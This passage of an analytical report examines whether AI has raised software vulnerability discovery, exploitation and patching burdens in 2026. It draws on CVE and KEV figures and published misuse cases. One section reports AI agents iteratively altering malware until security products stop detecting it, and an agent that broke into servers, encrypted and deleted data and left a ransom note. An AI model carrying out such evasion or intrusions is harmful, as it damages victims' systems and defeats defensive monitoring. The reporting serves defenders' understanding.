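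CVE counts were mixed early in the year at other organizations that collect flaws in other people's software. In Gamblin's figures for January to April, CVEs from VulDB, a vulnerability database that takes submissions from the public, rose 56% from a year earlier, to 2,210. Those from Patchstack, which specializes in add-ons for the website software WordPress, fell 43%, to 1,828. Patchstack may still have received more reports, since these figures count only published CVEs. But they suggest that the surge began with the big makers' products and had not yet reached some of the most widely used small ones.

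## Can hackers now build dedicated attack tools quickly and cheaply?

Attackers can write tools much faster with AI, and investigators have caught several groups doing it. There is less evidence for Weston's claim to ynet that they make a separate set of tools for each target. In most of the documented cases, they either kept one toolkit and used AI to keep changing it, or wrote small pieces of code as they went.

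### Weston's argument

Weston's claim that attackers no longer need to reuse their tools depends on how quickly and cheaply they can write new ones. A state-backed group might spend months on an attack framework, a set of programs for breaking into computers, controlling them and copying data out. If the group reuses the framework, defenders who have caught it once can look for its signature, a distinctive piece of its code or network traffic. Weston told ynet that a huge part of defence relies on recognising such patterns.

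An example with invented numbers shows why faster software development would change this. Suppose defenders have a one-in-ten chance of recognising an old tool, which would ruin an operation worth 100 days of work. Attackers who reuse the tool would then lose 10 days of work on average. Reuse is the better choice if a new tool takes 60 days to write, but not if AI cuts that to five.

The same calculation suggests that many attackers won't build dedicated tools. There is almost no chance that anyone will recognise an old tool used against a badly defended company, so reusing one stays cheaper however fast AI writes code.

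Weston also argues that vulnerabilities and exploits have become much cheaper, so defenders can no longer assume that break-ins will be rare and have a clear signature. The two parts of his argument are fairly independent, because a spy who logs in with a stolen password can use brand-new software without a new exploit, and a criminal can use a new exploit to install very old software.

### Five documented cases

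Three companies have published the most useful cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) came out in May. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), published on 1 July, describes an automated extortion attack that the security company Sysdig observed.

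| Case | Observer | What AI did | What people did | One target or many? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Anthropic | Rebuilt malicious software until security products missed it | Chose targets and adjusted the AI's instructions | One changing toolkit, more than 20 organisations |
| Database extortion | Clark, for Sysdig | Broke in, stole passwords, encrypted and deleted data | Set up the AI; otherwise unknown | Code written for one victim |
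| French-speaking political hacker | Anthropic | Helped write an exploit and several tools | One person directed everything | Some of each |
| Exploit for a login system | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Helped find the flaw and write the exploit | Planned the attack | Many |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Anthropic | Searched products for flaws, wrote and tested exploits | Set up the research and joined in some break-ins | Exploits for widely used products |

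### One toolkit that keeps changing

The Russian case is the closest to what Weston described. Anthropic's findings are consistent with public reports that link the group behind it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state operation. The group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malicious software. If a product did, the agents altered the software, rebuilt it and tested it again until no product detected it.

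This is good evidence that signatures are losing value, because a signature helps very little if the attacker replaces the code as soon as the signature starts detecting it. It is weaker evidence for dedicated tools, because the group used the same family of programs against ministries, embassies and drone makers, and rebuilt them when defenders noticed them rather than for each new target. Anthropic also qualifies the result, writing that capable attackers can now outpace detection "at least in theory".

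Another of its cases shows reuse even more clearly. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal found one approach that worked and repeated it with slight changes for each company. Because the attacks were so similar, the later companies could have learned a good deal from the first one attacked.

Several of the attackers also used frameworks that anyone can download. Defenders can study these frameworks in advance, which is the opposite of what Weston fears. But the frameworks also let people who could never have built one themselves carry out attacks.

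### Code written for one victim

Sysdig's case is a better example of code written for one target. An AI agent entered a server through a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It searched for passwords, then attacked a second server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

Clark counted more than 600 separate pieces of code that the agent wrote for the machines it found. The agent also corrected code that failed. In one case it went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds, much faster than a person could diagnose and correct the error.

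The agent was bad at extortion, however. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the data even by paying. The payment address was a well-known example from Bitcoin's documentation, which the AI may have reproduced from its training data. But the address also belongs to a real wallet, so the attacker may have supplied it, and Clark couldn't tell which had happened. A gang that reuses a tool can fix such mistakes, but a tool written from scratch each time can have new ones.

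It is uncertain how much of the work people did. Sysdig saw the code the agent sent but not the instructions the agent was given. Sysdig also never found out where the agent's password for the second server came from. Clark's description of an operation "driven end-to-end" by a language model therefore fits what happened on the servers better than it fits the planning, which Sysdig knew very little about.

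The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* noted that neither the victim, the police nor another security company had confirmed Sysdig's account, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. Microsoft has since seen a small number of intrusions with some of the same elements, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns*. These intrusions make Sysdig's account more believable but don't confirm its details.

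*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) described the idea before the attack, and a prototype of it built at New York University. The program contained written instructions instead of malicious code, and a language model wrote the code during an attack, so it varied from one machine to another. Microsoft's list of AI-enabled malware includes PromptLock, an experimental program that worked the same way and is probably the same prototype. Google has found two programs outside the laboratory, PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE, that use its Gemini model to write new code while they run. Google describes this kind of work as often experimental.

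In the spring of 2026, the French-speaking hacker went after 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14. At one of them, the hacker found a way to upload files and had a hidden control program written on the spot. But the hacker also used the same new exploit for WordPress, the website software, against at least four sites. When code takes little effort to produce, it seems sensible to write something new where the target requires it and otherwise reuse what works.

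### Are exploits getting cheaper?

Microsoft's searches have shown that AI makes flaws cheaper to find. Turning a flaw into an exploit takes more work, and unless the program is open source, attackers have to do it without the source code that Microsoft's engineers can read.

Google's case from May involved the first zero-day exploit that the company believes someone developed with AI. The exploit let an attacker who had a valid password skip the second step of a login, such as a code sent to a phone, in a popular tool for managing servers. Google's analysts were highly confident that AI had helped, because the script was full of textbook-style explanations and included a made-up severity score.

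The criminals planned to use this exploit on many victims at once, so it was cheap software for mass use, not a dedicated tool. Google told the maker of the vulnerable software about the flaw, which may have stopped the attack. The criminals also made errors that probably hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

The Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's report worked more systematically. Its AI agents examined the software of network devices and security products around the clock, guessed where flaws might be, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in a laboratory. One line of this work produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some may have been false alarms, but the group confirmed several new flaws in one major security product.

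Two members were undergraduates, but one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The case is better evidence that AI increases what a few trained people can do than that it replaces training.

State groups are also using AI on vulnerabilities that already have a CVE. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse CVEs and check exploits for them. Google's analysts thought the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. A larger collection would help attackers, though how soon they use exploits after a flaw becomes public is a separate question.

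### What the published numbers measure

Weston said Microsoft's data supported him. The company's 2026 Digital Defense Report, a yearly survey of attacks dated 1 October, is probably the nearest public equivalent to that data. It isn't independent confirmation, because Microsoft employs him. Microsoft (2026) wrote in the summary that AI was "lowering the cost of sophisticated capabilities", without saying by how much.

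The more specific figures mostly measure time, and they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| "Days to minutes", from Microsoft | Finding passwords, moving through a network and copying data out, after a break-in |
| 31 seconds, from Clark | Correcting one failed step |
| About three hours, from Anthropic | Going from one stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems |
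| More than a dozen in a month, from Anthropic | Possible zero-days from one automated search |

Only the last of these is about making exploits, and none is about how long it takes to build a complete framework. Faster break-ins suggest faster coding, since attackers typically need many small programs along the way, but an AI agent that runs existing tools without stopping would also make break-ins faster.

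Microsoft also wrote that finding a vulnerability and turning it into an attack is, in many cases, a matter of "simply writing a prompt". This is probably true for easy flaws, but the Chinese-speaking group built an elaborate system around its models and kept revising the exploits until they worked.

The cost is harder to establish, partly because some attackers don't pay for their AI. The French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, which give software access to a model and bill the keys' owner for its use. Clark makes the same point about extortion, which costs an attacker almost nothing if the agent runs on stolen access.

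The most convincing saving is in labour. According to Anthropic, the French-speaking hacker, working alone, built a complete search service for stolen personal data, with tens of millions of records. One person without AI might have managed that eventually, but surely not while also attacking 42 organisations.

### How common is this?

Anthropic has the largest public sample. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malicious software, and nearly 65% had used it to disguise code or files. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

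So writing attack code was already an ordinary use of AI among these people by early 2026, but much of it was modest. The category includes small scripts and software for managing fake accounts as well as serious spying tools. Tool development also became slightly less dominant, falling by 12% between the first and second halves of the year while some kinds of work inside victims' networks increased.

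The percentages don't measure how many attackers in general use AI. Anthropic sees only people who use Claude, and Guru and colleagues chose the accounts they had enough detail about. The five cases above are even less representative, since Anthropic says it picked its most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* reports that Microsoft, which sees attacks from the victims' side, found that attackers frequently generate custom malware with AI and that sophisticated groups run highly customised campaigns with little human involvement. These findings substantially support Weston, but Microsoft also wrote that choosing targets, making decisions and carrying out the most complex intrusions "remain manually driven in the majority of campaigns we observe". Presumably the first description applies to the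 most advanced users of AI and the second to attackers as a whole.

This may change quickly. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over a simulated company network in a 32-step test, although nobody was defending it. Microsoft estimates that open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers, are seven months behind closed ones at organising attacks. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, so open models may have reached a similar level around the time of Weston's interview. Attackers who use open models don't risk a provider noticing and banning them, and their cases wouldn't appear in a study like Anthropic's.

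### New code, familiar behaviour

Those who have examined these attacks seem to agree that the methods are mostly old. According to the introduction to Weston's interview, AI hasn't necessarily produced new attack techniques, but it lets attackers run "attack factories" at great speed. Microsoft wrote of the changes in its report that "none of these represent new attack methods". Clark found nothing new in the extortion attack's techniques, and Anthropic found no entirely new technique in any of its cases.

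That matters for detection, because a program with completely new code can still behave in recognisable ways. Extortion software has to encrypt or delete a great deal of data, and a spy has to send the stolen files somewhere. Security products that monitor for such behaviour don't rely on recognising the code, so the Russian group's constant rebuilding mainly threatens products that do.

AI-written code can also be recognisable, at least for now. The agent in the extortion case filled its code with comments explaining which databases were most valuable and why it was deleting them. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that CANFAIL, a program used against Ukrainian organisations, contained harmless filler code to hide its purpose, with comments noting that the filler did nothing. In another program, LONGSTREAM, the filler checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times.

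Defenders may not be able to rely on this for long. An attacker can tell the model to leave out the comments, and testing each version against security products, as the Russian group did, may show which other habits to remove.

Behaviour is harder to change, but it doesn't always look suspicious. DIGIT's *Microsoft reveals how quickly AI is weaponising vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that attackers got in through valid accounts in 20% of the break-ins that Microsoft's Defender Experts team observed, and that users ran something harmful themselves in another 30%. An attacker who logs in with a real employee's password and reads that employee's email is doing roughly what the employee does every day. New tools make little difference to such an attack, and even a perfect record of old tools would do little against it.

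## Are more vulnerabilities being used in attacks?

Attackers are exploiting more vulnerabilities than in 2025, but the increase is much smaller than the growth in reports and fixes. Between 1 January and 27 November 2026, CISA added 324 vulnerabilities to its KEV catalog, which lists those known to have been exploited. That is 45% more than in the same period of 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Of the 324, 41 were in Microsoft products, compared with 38 a year earlier.

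### How a flaw gets into the catalog

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry. The flaw must have a CVE number, there must be reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in a real attack, and affected organisations must have a clear remedy, usually an update from the maker.

A flaw counts as exploited even if the attack fails, for example because the target is immune, or if the target is a honeypot, a decoy computer that researchers set up to attract attacks. Searching the internet for vulnerable machines doesn't count, and neither does publishing a proof of concept.

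An entry therefore doesn't show how many attacks took place. In October 2026 CISA added a flaw in Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, although the company had seen only "very limited exploitation" of it, according to Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026). That flaw counts as one entry, as would one that criminals had used against thousands of companies.

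### Exploited flaws as a share of all flaws

By mid-October, 26 Microsoft vulnerabilities had appeared in the catalog in 2026, according to Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, quoted by Krebs on Security. That is about 0.65% of the more than 4,000 Microsoft had fixed by then. In November, Chris Goettl counted 217 entries against about 95,000 CVEs for all software makers, or 0.23%.

Goettl's count seems to leave out older flaws that attackers were still using. CISA had added 282 flaws by the end of October, well above his 217. But only 231 of the 324 flaws it had added by 27 November have a 2026 CVE number, which fits his figure much better. Reguly probably left out older flaws too. That is right for calculating the percentage of a year's new CVEs used in attacks, but a comparison of attacks between years should include older flaws.

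| January to 27 November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KEV additions, all makers | 224 | 324 | +45% |
| KEV additions, Microsoft | 38 | 41 | +8% |
| KEV additions that CISA links to ransomware | 29 | 28 | −3% |
| Flaws Microsoft fixed (BleepingComputer's count) | 1,111 | 5,425 | +388% |

The share of new flaws that attackers exploit has probably fallen. The German article *CISA KEV-Katalog* reports that CISA added 245 flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog in 2025, of which 94 dated from 2024 or earlier. The other 151 were new, and they make up 0.31% of the 48,185 CVEs that Trend Micro gives for the year. The 2026 share is 0.23% so far, but it may rise because attackers have had less time to exploit flaws published in the autumn.

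Microsoft's largest releases had very few zero-days. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post from Cisco's threat-research unit Talos, reports that attackers had exploited three of September's 975 flaws. October and November had one each. These figures include only exploitation Microsoft knew about when it released the fixes, so they leave out attacks that began afterwards.

### The sceptics' case

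In July Bloomberg found no rise in exploited flaws in the KEV catalog, despite the surge in discoveries. "We just aren't seeing the numbers to back up the doom and gloom prophets," Dustin Childs of Trend Micro said in the same story, which Business Standard carried.

CISA had added 172 flaws to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities by the end of July, 13% more than in the same months of 2025, so "no rise" was slightly too strong. But additions had grown by 30% the year before, according to *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), so there was no sign that AI had sped them up.

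From August to 27 November, however, CISA added 152 flaws, more than double the 72 in the same period of 2025. Part of that gap exists because CISA added few flaws in autumn 2025, but the pace also rose during 2026, from about 25 a month through July to about 39 a month afterwards. The total passed 300 in November, exceeding the 290 to 300 that Trend Micro had projected in its table for the whole year.

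Some of the increase could come from changes in how CISA runs the catalog. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month* shows 226 additions in March 2022 and three that July, a drop that surely had more to do with CISA's work on a new catalog than with attackers. In June 2026, CISA replaced the directive that tells federal agencies how to handle the entries. According to Tenable, agencies must now fix the most dangerous flaws within three days but can leave lower-risk ones until their next system upgrade. CISA might add lower-risk flaws more readily if they create less work for agencies, though there is no direct evidence that it does.

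A separate count makes a real increase more likely. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security. The monthly average rose by about two thirds. Among flaws that Google rates high-risk, the number exploited rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in those eight months, or four times as many per month. This fourfold increase is the best evidence against the sceptics, although it depends on Google's own risk ratings.

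Even so, exploitation has grown far less than discovery, and there are plausible reasons for the gap. Hinton (2026) explains in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and that they use the same ones against many organisations. A criminal who already has a dependable way into a common product gains little from a second. Software makers also find many of the new flaws themselves and can fix them before anyone else notices.

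FIRST, the association of security teams, compares new CVEs to heavy rain and the flaws that attackers use to the much smaller amount of water that threatens to flood the house. In June it said the share of CVEs needing urgent action had held steady through the year, Help Net Security reported. Because the total is growing, a steady share still means that more flaws need urgent action.

Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI that VulnCheck studied, or 1.3%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That is about the same as VulnCheck's rate for all flaws. Only one of the 126 CVEs from Anthropic's Project Glasswing had been exploited. The study covers the first half of 2026, before Microsoft's record releases, and 14 cases are too few for a precise rate. Still, the similar rates don't support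 the idea that AI mostly finds flaws nobody would bother to use.

### What the catalog could be missing

CISA doesn't know about every attack. VulnCheck's catalog gained nearly 500 entries in the first half of 2026, more than three times CISA's 146. Ryan Dewhurst, who runs the exploitation-tracking company KEVIntel, argues that CISA's list is authoritative but incomplete. He says it can be slow because CISA is a large organisation, and that it leans towards the needs of US federal agencies (Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them all* (2026)). Some intruders also remove evidence of their attacks. Cisco warned in October that attackers who took full control of its email gateway might do this.

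Missing entries make CISA's total too low, but they don't necessarily hide a trend. If CISA misses two thirds of exploited flaws every year, its count still doubles when the real number doubles. Missing entries would hide a trend only if attackers had become harder to detect. That may have happened, since AI helps attackers disguise their tools, but nobody has measured how much exploitation now goes undetected.

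A stronger objection is that flaws are often listed as exploited long after they are published. In VulnCheck's data, the median delay was 80 days in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a flaw from Microsoft's October release wouldn't be listed until about New Year. CISA can list flaws much faster, and Rapid7 (2026) found a median of five days in 2025. The two figures probably differ because VulnCheck's includes old flaws that attackers have only recently started to use. Either way, the counts for the autumn's flaws will keep growing. About a third of the entries that Rosendahl examined had CVE numbers from 2025 or earlier.

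Attackers could also be holding flaws in reserve. Microsoft warns that well-funded groups may be able to stockpile zero-days they find with AI, according to Help Net Security. An unused flaw leaves no evidence, so no count of attacks can rule this out. But a stockpile is riskier to keep when Microsoft is searching the same code with similar models, because any month's fixes could make part of it useless. Attackers might therefore hurry to use what they have. Google saw 22 zero-days exploited in August, twice the monthly average for 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026)). That is consistent with attackers hurrying, though a single month's rise could easily be chance.

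### How quickly attackers exploit flaws

How quickly attackers exploit flaws supports Weston more than the number of flaws they exploit. Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future told Bloomberg that the average time attackers took to exploit a vulnerability fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026. Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report gives a median well below 24 hours. Rapid7 found an average of three days in the third quarter of 2026, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026).

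These figures measure different intervals:

| Measured by | Result | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future | Average of 72 hours in 2025, 24 in 2026 | Not stated | Exploitation |
| Microsoft | Median well below 24 hours, July 2025–June 2026 | Discovery "in the wild" | Weaponization |
| Rapid7 | Average of three days, July–September 2026 | Public disclosure | Exploitation |
| Rapid7 | Median of 8.5 days in 2024, 5 in 2025 | Publication | KEV entry |
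| VulnCheck | Median of 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 | CVE publication | Entry in VulnCheck's list |

Weaponization means turning a flaw into a working exploit, which an attacker may do well before attacking anyone. CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalog only after an attack, because it needs evidence that one happened. So Microsoft's interval can end before an attack starts, while the catalog figures include the time it takes to notice one. Comparing Microsoft's 24 hours with VulnCheck's 80 days therefore doesn't show which company is right.

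Averages and medians can also differ widely. If attackers exploit three flaws after one, one and 28 days, the median is one day and the average is ten. Rapid7's average of three days is striking because a few slow cases would have pushed it up. But it comes from only 43 high-severity and critical flaws, 34 of which an attacker could exploit without logging in or tricking a user.

All these figures leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploited, so an average of 24 hours doesn't mean that a typical new vulnerability will be attacked within a day. Some comparisons between years are also biased. A flaw published in June 2026 and first exploited in 2027 can't yet count towards the 2026 average, so the average time to exploitation for recent flaws can look shorter than it will once the slower cases are included. Leslie's figures may have this problem, depending on how Recorded Future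 grouped the flaws.

Still, every company that compared two periods found a fall, and they seem unlikely to have all made the same mistake. The gain appears to come mostly after publication. In VulnCheck's data, the share of exploited flaws with evidence of attacks on or before publication day fell from 29% in 2025 to 23% in early 2026. Rosendahl's closest equivalent, the share of new CVEs that entered the KEV catalog on the day of publication, rose only from 27% to 29%.

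### How a fix can help an attacker

Microsoft fixes a flaw by changing the program, and anyone can compare the old and new versions, which can show roughly where the flaw was. The public description of the flaw gives further clues, such as what an attacker could achieve. A fix can therefore help attackers target people who haven't installed it.

This used to take a skilled person a long time, so attackers had to be selective. AI can do much of the reading. Google's researchers think that flaws already public account for most of the growth in exploitation. They also think AI may be helping attackers use the fixes and announcements, but they haven't shown this. CISA (2026) also warned in June that AI may further shorten the time between a fix and the first attacks.

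A flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software shows how a defender's discovery can lead to attacks. An AI research agent found the flaw. After the flaw became public, one group of attackers exploited it within four days and five more within a week. Without the AI's discovery, those groups might not have known about the flaw. But someone else could have found it later and kept it secret, which would have been worse for customers.

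More than 1,000 Microsoft fixes in a month give attackers more clues to follow, but also more code changes to sort through. Before AI, that volume might have protected customers a little. The protection weakens as models get better at picking out the changes that matter. Fixes to cloud services don't create the same problem because Microsoft can install them for everyone at once.

### How intruders get in

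Microsoft's incident responders, who investigate break-ins at customers, found that attackers got in by exploiting public-facing applications in 24% of intrusions between July 2025 and June 2026, up from 15% a year earlier. A public-facing application is software that anyone on the internet can reach, such as a company's web server.

If the responders handled 1,000 cases in each year (an invented number), exploits accounted for 150 in the first and 240 in the second. That increase could happen even if attackers used no more flaws than before, because one flaw can let them into hundreds of companies but would appear only once in the KEV catalog. Conversely, a spy might use ten new flaws against ten ministries, which would add ten entries to the catalog but only ten break-ins to the world's total.

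The 24% is a share of the cases that Microsoft's team investigated, so it also depends on which customers asked for help and what other attackers were doing. Phishing, in which attackers trick people with false messages, grew faster, from 7% to 23%. Last year's edition of the same report gave 28% for phishing and social engineering together and 18% for unpatched web systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily*. The categories evidently differ between editions, and a change in how staff classify cases could explain some of the change in the percentages.

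The timing also makes it hard to connect the 24% to Weston's number. Only the last few months of the period came after March, and the period ended before Microsoft's fixes tripled in July. Most of the increase in break-ins through exploits must therefore have other causes, or reflect AI use that began before the surge in reports.

### How far Weston's warning follows from his number

CISA had added 41 Microsoft entries by 27 November. It would have added about 185 if attackers had exploited as many Microsoft flaws per 100 fixes as they did in 2025. Attackers have clearly exploited the new flaws at a far lower rate than researchers and Microsoft's staff found them.

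A ninefold rise in reports would bring a similar rise in attacks only if attackers used AI models in the same way as the people who send the reports, and if a shortage of flaws had been holding attackers back. There is some evidence for the first condition, including the Chinese-speaking group's automated search for zero-days. The second is doubtful for most attackers, who can send a phishing message, log in with a stolen password or reuse an old exploit. It is more plausible for spies who want to enter a few well-defended networks, but their attacks are the least likely to be counted.

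The shorter time to exploitation, the autumn's KEV additions and Google's count of high-risk flaws support Weston's warning better than his ninefold figure does. All three suggest that the danger has grown, but several times less than the number of reports, except perhaps among the flaws Google considers most serious. The rise in reports adds to the danger mainly because it leads to more fixes, and each fix gives attackers a clue they can use until customers install it.

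## Can repair keep pace with discovery, and what does Weston propose?

Microsoft now fixes more than ten times as many flaws a month as it did in March, but it hasn't said how many known flaws remain unfixed. Many of its business customers then take weeks to install the fixes. Weston wants the industry to rely less on repair, by building software in ways that rule out whole kinds of flaw and by giving defenders AI agents of their own. Google's experience supports the first idea, but the support for the second is mostly Microsoft's own claims.

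### The backlog in May

The best evidence about the repair work inside Microsoft comes from a recorded meeting in mid-May that ProPublica described. Mythos had found the 231 critical and important flaws in SharePoint in April, and it found even more in the first half of May. A manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up.

The SharePoint staff planned to finish fixing the critical flaws, turn to the important ones in August, and then start on roughly 300 moderate ones. Some important flaws that Microsoft knew about in April would therefore wait at least three months, the full 90 days that Google's Project Zero gives other software makers to fix a flaw. An internal document listed hundreds of critical and important flaws in other products, such as Microsoft 365, Teams and Copilot, and engineers had yet to fix most of them.

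Microsoft told ProPublica that it had invested heavily in staff and AI tools for triage. A spokesperson played down the 31 May deadline that managers had set, saying attackers had been getting faster for years. The company wouldn't say how many of the flaws it had fixed since the meeting.

Public releases don't show whether the SharePoint team caught up. October's release covered 36 flaws in SharePoint Server, according to Splashtop's *Octobre 2026 Le Patch Tuesday bat à nouveau le record du CVE* (2026). At that rate, fixing 231 flaws would take more than six months. But other months' releases may have covered more, and fixes to the online version of SharePoint often get no CVE.

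Microsoft doesn't normally send moderate flaws to the engineers, so the plan to fix 300 of them was a change in practice. There was little sign of that change by the autumn, when the October and November releases each contained only one moderate flaw.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency, told ProPublica that Microsoft may be underestimating these flaws. An attacker can chain several minor ones into a serious attack, and so can Mythos. Nguyen now advises Anthropic, which makes Mythos, but his argument doesn't depend on that role. He wants companies to fix flaws of every grade. November's only exploited flaw, the one in Outlook, was rated moderate.

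Microsoft replied that it had long taken chaining into account, and that AI was making it rethink some low and moderate ratings. Its approach is defensible, because a chain of four flaws fails if Microsoft fixes any one of them. But an attacker with hundreds of minor flaws to choose from can often replace the one Microsoft fixed. How much that matters depends on how many of the 300 could substitute for one another, and ProPublica doesn't report that number.

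### How a backlog grows

In an invented example, a team finds 300 flaws a month and can fix 200. After three months, it adds staff and better tools and can fix 350 a month.

| Month | Found | Fixed | Still waiting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| 4 | 300 | 350 | 250 |
| 6 | 300 | 350 | 150 |
| 9 | 300 | 350 | 0 |

The team needs six months to clear the backlog from three months of falling behind, even though it has become 75% faster. If it always fixes the worst flaws first, and 200 of each month's 300 are critical or important, the backlog contains only moderate flaws. The team fixes severe flaws promptly, while the first moderate ones wait three months or more.

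The number of fixes jumps in month 4 even though discovery never changes. Microsoft's steady autumn rate of roughly 1,200 fixes a month could therefore mean that discovery had levelled off, or that its engineers had reached their limit while the queue kept growing.

Microsoft is trying to use AI to increase the number of flaws it can repair. In July, it wrote that AI helps Windows engineers understand a flaw, proposes a fix that suits the surrounding code, looks for the same mistake elsewhere and picks the tests that the change is most likely to affect. People still review the code. In a post about MDASH, its flaw-finding system, Microsoft said that each finding gets an owner and becomes ordinary engineering work "rather than stalling in a backlog". But the owner may not have time to fix the flaw, as the May meeting showed.

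### Will the flaws run out?

If Windows contains a fixed number of old flaws, each fix leaves one fewer to find. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET argues in WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) that AI can search through 30 years of software, which people never could, and might eventually reach the end of it. Developers can use the same tools to check new programs before release. The number of discoveries would then peak and fall. He admits this may be "misplaced optimism".

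Research he describes in the same article gives a reason for doubt. Yan Shoshitaishvili and his undergraduate students at Arizona State University searched the Linux kernel with older GPT models and found about 300 flaws, while Mythos had reportedly found 479. The team attributed the difference to how Mythos organised the work, so they gave their own models a similar routine, and the total rose to about 600. After training on the characteristics of known flaws, the models found about 1,000. By then the models were finding flaws faster than the team could write them up with an analysis and a proposed fix for each.

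In these searches, better methods uncovered hundreds more flaws that were already in the kernel, so a search that finds few may have missed others that its method couldn't detect.

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. The same method would work for software flaws. Suppose two teams each find 100 flaws in the same program. If 50 are on both lists, the program probably contains about 200 flaws that methods like theirs can find (100 × 100 ÷ 50). If only five are on both, the estimate is 2,000. Duplicate reports are a nuisance to MSRC, but they would be a hopeful sign if they made up a growing share of valid reports.

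The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but searches by teams using similar models are not. The teams will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, so the estimate will be too low. The growth in duplicates at Google and in the Linux project is therefore only weak evidence that undiscovered flaws are running out.

For now, people close to the work expect the increase to continue. Microsoft said in May that it expected its releases to keep growing for some time, and later told ProPublica that the volume "will not be plateauing for a bit". In September, according to CyberScoop, Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative wrote that AI-assisted discovery "shows no signs of slowing down". November's release was smaller than October's, but one month's fall is weak evidence of a slowdown when backlogs affect the totals. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch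 Tuesday forecast* (2026), published on 4 December, predicted no break at the end of the year.

### Why customers don't install every fix at once

Microsoft bundles many fixes into each update, so October's 1,413 flaws needed only 176 updates, by Splashtop's count. An ordinary PC needs very few of those updates.

The work has therefore grown much more slowly than the number of flaws. According to Help Net Security, the number of CVEs from all software makers in 2026 was already 114% above the 2025 total, while the number of patches in the catalog of Ivanti, which sells patching software, had risen 22%. The number of patches is a better measure of a customer's workload than the number of CVEs, but it is imperfect because an update that changes 1,000 things has more ways to break something than one that changes 80.

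That is why companies test updates first. They typically install them on a few unimportant machines and check that the programs they depend on still work before updating the rest. Updates often break software from other makers, and Microsoft can't test every combination. Waseem Ahmed, a head of engineering at a security company, writes in SC Media's *What Microsoft’s largest Patch Tuesday update means to security teams* (2026) that this testing falls on a few overloaded people, often outside working hours. A survey by the security company Socura found that 22% of UK security chiefs had called in sick or booked a holiday to avoid Patch Tuesday, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026). That figure is less striking than it looks because it includes people who just scheduled their holidays around the date.

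Their caution has some basis. According to @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026), September's Windows update stopped some USB headsets and other audio devices from working, and Microsoft didn't fully repair the fault until November. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* reports that Microsoft also had to release an emergency patch to repair what September's fixes broke.

Testing doesn't catch every bug. On 12 and 13 November an outage affected about 80% of Microsoft 365 customers, mainly in Exchange Online and Teams. Help Net Security attributes it to a bug from a July software update that appeared only under heavier loads than Microsoft had tested. Customers couldn't have prevented the outage, because Microsoft runs those services. Repairing them centrally protects all customers quickly, but a faulty update can also reach all of them.

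Delaying updates also carries risk. Nuno Costa, a Microsoft director responsible for delivering Windows updates, published figures from a sample of businesses in August. Fewer than half of their devices had the month's update after two weeks, and about a quarter still lacked it after four, according to OKDIARIO's *Más de 1.100 fallos en un solo parche de Windows* (2026).

Other Microsoft data, in Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*, agree with this and show that PCs are the quick part:

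| System | Median time to patch |
|---|---|
| Windows workstations | About two weeks |
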